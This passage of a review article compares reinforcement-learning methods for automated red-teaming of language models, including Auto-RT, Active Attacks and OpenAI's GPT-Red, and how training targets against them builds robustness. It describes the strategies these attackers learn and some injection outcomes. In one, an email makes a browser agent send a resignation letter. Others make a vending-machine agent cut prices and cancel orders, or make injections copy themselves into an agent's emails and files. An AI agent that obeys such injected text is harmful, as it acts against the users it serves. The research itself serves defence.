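The method also did much worse with specific goals. Samvelyan and colleagues generated ten attacks for each of 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and counted an attack as successful if any of four replies met its goal. Attacks succeeded for only seven behaviours according to the benchmark's own judge, and for 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same language model to write its attacks, succeeded for one and 11 respectively. As in OpenAI's jailbreak test, eliciting something harmful was much easier than eliciting what the goal specified.

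In one defence test, a fixed collection of attacks quickly became outdated. After the team tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 1,200 attacks from 12 grids, the success rate of attacks in three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. When the team ran the whole search again on the tuned model, the new attacks succeeded 39% of the time.

### Searching for strategies that work on many goals

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, search for general strategies. One model writes a strategy without seeing a goal, and a second model applies it to each goal. Reinforcement learning trains only the first model. The method intentionally rewards strategies that work on many goals, so it favors reusable templates, while the two-stage design is meant to discourage them. Its variety has to come from differences between strategies.

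The system checks each attempt before querying the target. If the strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or the second model's attack no longer matches the goal, the attempt ends with a penalty. The remaining attacks go to both the target and a copy of it with weakened safety training. An attack earns 0 if it fails on the copy, 1 if it works only on the copy and 2 if it works on both.

A copy that is too weak would accept almost anything, so the attacker would learn little about the real target from it. Liu and colleagues therefore make a series of increasingly weak copies. An attack that works on one copy should normally work on all the weaker ones, so they count the exceptions and choose the last copy before the count rises sharply.

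They tested the two additions separately. Success is the average over the 100 best strategies, and a lower similarity means more varied strategies.

| Training method | Success on Vicuna 7B | Similarity | Success on Gemma 2 2B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 0.64 | 6.2% | 0.52 |
| With early checks | 36.5% | 0.57 | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| With weakened copy | 40.5% | 0.66 | 25.3% | 0.54 |
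| With both | 56.4% | 0.57 | 48.2% | 0.46 |

The weakened copy mainly raises attack success, but alone it makes the strategies slightly more alike. The early checks counteract this, and using both raises success more than expected from their separate gains.

The full method had the highest success rate on 13 of 16 targets. The clearest exception was R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks, where prompting with a few examples achieved 27% and Auto-RT 12%. The success rate also counts only the 100 strategies that did best on the test goals, which inflates every method's score and favours methods whose strategies vary more in quality.

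Liu and colleagues also measured variety by defending each target against the first set of strategies, then attacking it again. On Vicuna 7B, Auto-RT still succeeded 46.8% of the time, while the success rate fell to 20.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.2% for an attacker trained by imitation. Success after the defence is better evidence of different methods than embedding distance is, because an attacker that only changes its wording should do badly.

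These figures come from the 2025 version of *Auto-RT*, and the published results may differ. The abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement over existing methods of up to 16.63%, while the 2025 version shows a gain of about 41 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Main source of variety | What the reward needs | What the tester trains |
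|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage design | Generated goals and example attacks | A yes/no question for each goal | The attacker |
| Curiosity | Difference from all earlier attacks | One judge and well-chosen weights | The attacker |
| DiveR-CT | Difference from the most similar earlier attacks | One judge and a threshold | The attacker |
| GFlowNet and retraining | Exploration and a store of successes | One judge and the starting attacker's probabilities | An exploring attacker, then a fresh one |
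| Jailbreak-R1 | Existing attacks and differences within a group | A judge, a goal classifier and weakened targets | The attacker |
| Rainbow Teaming | Categories that the tester defines | A judge that compares two replies | Nothing |
| Auto-RT | Differences between strategies | A judge, a goal check and a weakened target | The strategy writer |

Published success rates can't be used to rank these designs, even when the target model is the same. Five of the papers report results for Llama 2 7B Chat, but the success rate in each measures something different.

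| Source | Result | What it counts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 196 attacks | All successes found during training | Hate-speech classifier |
| Lee and colleagues | 62.7% | Attacks sampled from the final attacker | Llama Guard |
| Guo and colleagues | 65.5% | Attacks on HarmBench goals | HarmBench classifier |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | About 92% | The best attack found for each cell | GPT-4 |
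| Liu and colleagues | 13.5% | The average of the 100 best strategies | Llama Guard 2 |

Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the methods share a target, a judge and a measure. Such comparisons exist between DiveR-CT, curiosity and ordinary reinforcement learning, and among the six attackers that Lee and colleagues tested. Of these alternatives, only curiosity has been compared with the two-stage design in this way, in OpenAI's jailbreak experiments. Curiosity can't be used to compare the two-stage design indirectly with the others, because its own results vary with the target, judge and weights, from strong against GPT-2 to 0% against Gemma.

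The choice therefore depends mostly on what a tester wants to learn. Curiosity and DiveR-CT suit someone who can recognise a bad reply but can't list the failures in advance. DiveR-CT is easier to use on a new target because it adjusts the weight on success automatically. Neither method suits indirect prompt injection, which has no general judge.

A team that tests many models for the same broad kind of harm would benefit more from a GFlowNet with retraining, because the team can reuse stored attacks on each new target. Retraining could also be added after the two-stage method. The tester would save every successful attack with its goal, then train a fresh attacker on an equal number of attacks for each goal. This might recover methods that the attacker used early in training and later dropped, though none of these papers tests it.

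Jailbreak-R1's imitation stage is most useful when a good collection of attacks exists and the starting model rarely succeeds without that stage. For a new kind of misbehaviour, there may be no attacks to imitate, in which case it is easier to start from generated goals with weak examples.

Rainbow Teaming suits a tester who already knows which categories matter and wants one strong attack for each without training an attacker. The finished grid also shows where the target is weak more clearly than thousands of unsorted attacks would. Auto-RT is better for finding a few general methods that a developer can then defend against, provided the tester can make a weakened copy of the target. Liu and colleagues made this copy by prompting alone when they couldn't change the target's weights. Against Llama 3 70B, this raised the attack success rate to 15%, from 5% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

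## Training against targets that change

Most of the attackers described so far train against a fixed target, so an attack that works once keeps earning reward. If the target learns to resist the attack the attacker uses most, that attack stops earning reward and training shifts the attacker towards others.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the starting attacker is equally likely to write two attacks, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes the first about 55 times as often as the second. If the target then learns to resist the first attack and its reward drops to 0.1, the best policy writes the second about 55 times as often as the first. The attacker is narrow at each stage, so researchers have to save attacks from every stage to get variety.

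Ge, Zhou and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in 2023, called multi-round automatic red-teaming (MART). Tava describes MART as alternating between improving the attacker and improving its target.

### Active Attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, add a second change. Each time the target improves, they also restart the attacker. Their method works as follows:

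1. The attacker writes attacks, the target answers them, and a judge gives the probability that each reply is harmful.
2. The system saves every attack and its reward in a temporary store. It also copies the successful ones into a permanent collection.
3. Training updates the attacker, using the GFlowNet objective and the temporary store.
4. After a set number of updates, the system tells the target to refuse each attack in the permanent collection. It then trains the target to give the same refusals without being told to.
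5. The system restores the attacker's original weights, empties the temporary store and begins another round.

After five rounds, a new attacker learns to imitate the attacks collected in all five. This step closely resembles the retraining stage that Lee and colleagues used.

An attacker that has spent a whole round on one kind of attack may no longer produce the others, so training can't reinforce them. Restoring the attacker's original weights lets it produce those attacks again.

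Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker and four small open models as targets. To compare methods, they took 1,024 attacks from each, trained copies of the targets to refuse them, and tested those copies with attacks from various methods. Each reinforcement-learning method had the same number of queries. The table averages the results over the four targets.

| Source of the attacks used to train the target | Attacks resisted |
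|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% |
| Prompted attacker | 52.3% |
| Supervised attacker | 55.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet and retraining | 91.0% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% |

In its abstract, as published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Active Attacks* reports that the method improved "cross-attack success rates" from 0.07% to 31.28%. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against targets trained on the new method's attacks, while the new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against targets trained on GFlowNet attacks. So the new attacks cover nearly everything the GFlowNet found, and a good deal that it missed. The "more than 400×" gain in the abstract compares these two rates, which come from different attackers and different targets, so it doesn't measure how much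 more successful an attacker became against the same target.

The new attacks also covered more kinds of harm. Yun and colleagues noticed that a GFlowNet's attacks could be far apart in embedding distance but fall into only a few harm categories. In their printed examples, all three GFlowNet prompts ask how to find out where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues therefore sorted attacks into the judge's harm categories and measured the share of pairs in different categories. This share rose for about five rounds and then levelled off.

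Training the GFlowNet took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and periodically training the target added 78 minutes, or about 6%. The attacks collected against the smallest Qwen target also raised resistance to between 97% and 99% in nine other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. With GFlowNet attacks, resistance in the same nine models ranged from 56% to almost 100%.

The near-perfect resistance result has two weaknesses. First, the test attacks came from attackers that had finished training, so the result doesn't show what a new attacker could do against the final target. A new attacker can do much better, as Samvelyan and colleagues found when they ran a new search against their tuned model. Second, the target learned only to refuse, but one of the printed attacks asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race, which a model ought to answer. Yun and colleagues checked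 that the trained target kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those test knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model refuses reasonable questions on sensitive subjects.

### The attacker behind a browser update

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to improve Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker could test an injection in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator showed how the agent would react, including its private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker then revised the injection and tried again, often several times.

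In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this kind and released it to all Atlas users. The post reports no success rates for the attacker or either version of the agent, so it does not show how well the method worked.

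This already meant training against a changing target, but the target changed slowly, with a new version of the agent after each discovery. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, trains the attacker and its targets at the same time.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red practises on ordinary tasks for AI agents that OpenAI has converted into attack scenarios. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free afternoon in a calendar. The attacker might be allowed to rewrite the description of one calendar entry, with the goal of getting the assistant to answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The real goals are more serious, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting a directory. The tasks include web browsing, email, coding and reading images. Each round of training has these steps:

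1. The system picks a task, a target and a place where the attacker may insert text, along with a goal that suits the task.
2. The attacker drafts an attack and tests it on the target. It sees the result, often including the target's whole sequence of actions, and can revise the attack many times.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and the system discards the earlier tests.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
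5. The system inserts a valid attack into the task and lets the target continue.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the target carries out the goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check limits the attacker to what a realistic adversary could do, such as controlling one web page but not the search engine that found it. For jailbreaks, the system also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. The target's reward depends on finishing the user's task, which discourages it from refusing everything.

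OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The targets included GPT-5.5 and earlier models.

### What changed from the two-stage design

GPT-Red still receives a goal for each attack and a reward for achieving it. Like Beutel and colleagues' attacker, it makes several attempts in a row. Their attacker could not learn to plan ahead, but GPT-Red's reward depends on the final attack, so a failed attempt can still lead to a higher reward if it reveals a weakness. GPT-Red is also given the target's responses, while the earlier attacker was given only scores.

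This method drops the example attacks and the reward for staying close to them. The rewards OpenAI describes also have no term for diversity, so variety has to come from the range of tasks, goals and targets, and from targets that learn.

OpenAI criticizes earlier trained attackers for having "narrow goals with few environments", citing Perez and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues, and MART among others. This is partly a criticism of the company's own research, since Kai Xiao worked on both the two-stage design and GPT-Red. The point about environments is fair to the two-stage design, which placed injections only in web pages during training. The point about goals is less obviously fair, because the design used thousands of them. However, most of the printed ones require only a sentence or two in the target's reply, while GPT-Red's goals can require an agent to take harmful actions over several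 steps.

### Which findings have data behind them

OpenAI explains why GPT-Red's design should produce varied attacks, but publishes measurements for only some of the explanation.

| Finding | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| The attacker finds new methods after a target learns to resist old ones | Success rates during a large run, with repeated falls and recoveries |
| Later versions of the attacker are better against most versions of the target | Success rates for pairs of saved versions |
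| Learning attackers make a target more robust than prompted ones do | Robustness during training with three kinds of attacker |
| Training only the attacker makes it worse against unfamiliar targets and more likely to collapse | Description only |
| Training with a single target often leads to collapse | Description only, from preliminary experiments |
| An attacker facing many targets tailors its attacks to each | Success rates when attacks on one target are tried on eight others |
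| GPT-Red's attacks are varied even within one task | Description only, from reading the attacks |

The two claims about collapse are the most relevant to the two-stage design, but neither has numbers to support it. The data on tailored attacks come from an experiment with nine frozen targets, so they support using many targets but not using targets that change. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with an attacker trained against a single target.

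When attacks fail to transfer, the attacker is using different attacks on different targets, but it may have only one for each. An attacker with nine targets could collapse to nine attacks, just as one with 100 goals could collapse to 100. OpenAI reports no measure of diversity that would rule this out.

The evidence that a learning attacker helps the target is stronger, because it comes from a controlled comparison. In smaller experiments, OpenAI trained a target against a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned alongside the target. The target's robustness to unfamiliar attacks rose fastest and ended highest with the attacker that learned.

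### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

For its main test of the attacker, GPT-Red, OpenAI made an internal copy of a public prompt-injection competition from 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on the competition's scenarios or goals. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

Some of this lead came from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans with only a prompt and a single attempt. It did much better once it could query the target, though still not as well as GPT-Red. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. The competition couldn't test people's ability to find new scenarios because the scenarios were fixed in advance.

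In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten unfamiliar scenarios, with three runs apiece. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel a customer's order. This is only one case, but GPT-Red succeeded against a working agent that it knew only from a description and a simulation.

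### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red. For several months before that, it had trained earlier models against earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

To test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks beyond those it was trained on, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. It also kept one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding data, out of training.

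| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unfamiliar datasets and agentic coding | Resisted more than 50% in every test and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Less than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red, in which the attacker writes as the user | 0.05% succeeded against the largest version |

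The first row has the worst results and is probably the most informative, because it combines strong attacks with unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI notes that errors in the labels and rewards keep some of these scores below 100% for any model. Even so, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded in at least some tests.

The human attacks are an easier test because they were written against older models and couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's new attacks were partly adaptive. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attempt, but it had trained only against targets up to GPT-5.5. The figure of less than 4% may therefore rise once OpenAI trains a successor to GPT-Red against GPT-5.6.

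GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks in one class of direct injection discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in much more than their training against GPT-Red, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from that training. OpenAI says the training did not affect general capabilities or make the model more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

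### Evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that its abilities don't reach real attackers. Outsiders therefore can't test the attacker, but they can test the models trained on its attacks.

Yin and colleagues came closest to an independent test. Their small attacker often beat GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra after training on easier targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these are the two cheaper models in the family, and Sol is the flagship. The 0.05% figure covers direct injections against Sol, so the results don't contradict each other. But they do show that a GPT-5.6 model can resist an attacker completely at first and still be vulnerable to one with a better training plan.

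OpenAI has also expanded GPT-Red's goals. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the attacker found injections that get an agent to copy them into its own emails or files, where another agent might read them. OpenAI saw this only in simulations. It published the finding in September and has since made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training. So people still decide which newly discovered failures the attacker should pursue, even when its targets learn.

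### Why Tava's attackers narrowed anyway

Updating the target delayed narrowing in Tava's experiments but didn't prevent it. This result seems to conflict with those of Active Attacks and GPT-Red, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

Tava's target may not have changed enough. Each update used at most 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests. By the eighth round, the target had learned to prefer the refusal in all of the last 20 training pairs, but this did little to stop new attacks. In the last four attacker updates, 57% to 65% of the attacks still succeeded, even though most began with the same four words. Because the attacker's most common pattern kept earning reward, training did not push the attacker away from it. Active Attacks instead trains its target on everything collected so far.

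Tava's attacker kept its weights from one round to the next, while Active Attacks resets its attacker to the original weights. Yun and colleagues' main comparison introduces the target's training and the attacker's restarts at the same time, so it can't show which of them produced the variety. Restarting Tava's attacker after each target update would help separate the two effects.

The studies also measure different things. Tava measured how varied one attacker's attacks on the same goal were at a single moment, while Active Attacks pools attacks from all its rounds. Suppose five attackers, one per round, each write many near-copies, and the average distance between attacks is 0.05 within a round and 0.60 across rounds. About a fifth of the pairs in the pool come from the same round, so the pool's diversity is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.60, or 0.49. The pool is varied even though each attacker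 has collapsed. That is good enough for someone who wants training data, but not for someone who wants a single attacker with many methods.

GPT-Red differs from Tava's attacker in almost every respect, including its size, its tasks, its ability to test attacks and its many targets. OpenAI's account suggests that the number of targets matters, since the company saw collapse in self-play with only one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that attacks became less varied when they trained an attacker and a single target in alternation. Three groups have therefore seen attacks narrow with a single changing target, though OpenAI gives no figures.

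Making the target learn faster risks producing one that resists every attack, which leaves the attacker with nothing to learn from. To avoid this, Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone first, so that the target doesn't dominate. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains an attacker together with an agent, gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's results vary between attempts, on the hypothesis that these tasks keep both models improving. A population of targets might have a similar effect without special weighting, because an attack that fails against the strongest can still succeed against a weaker one.
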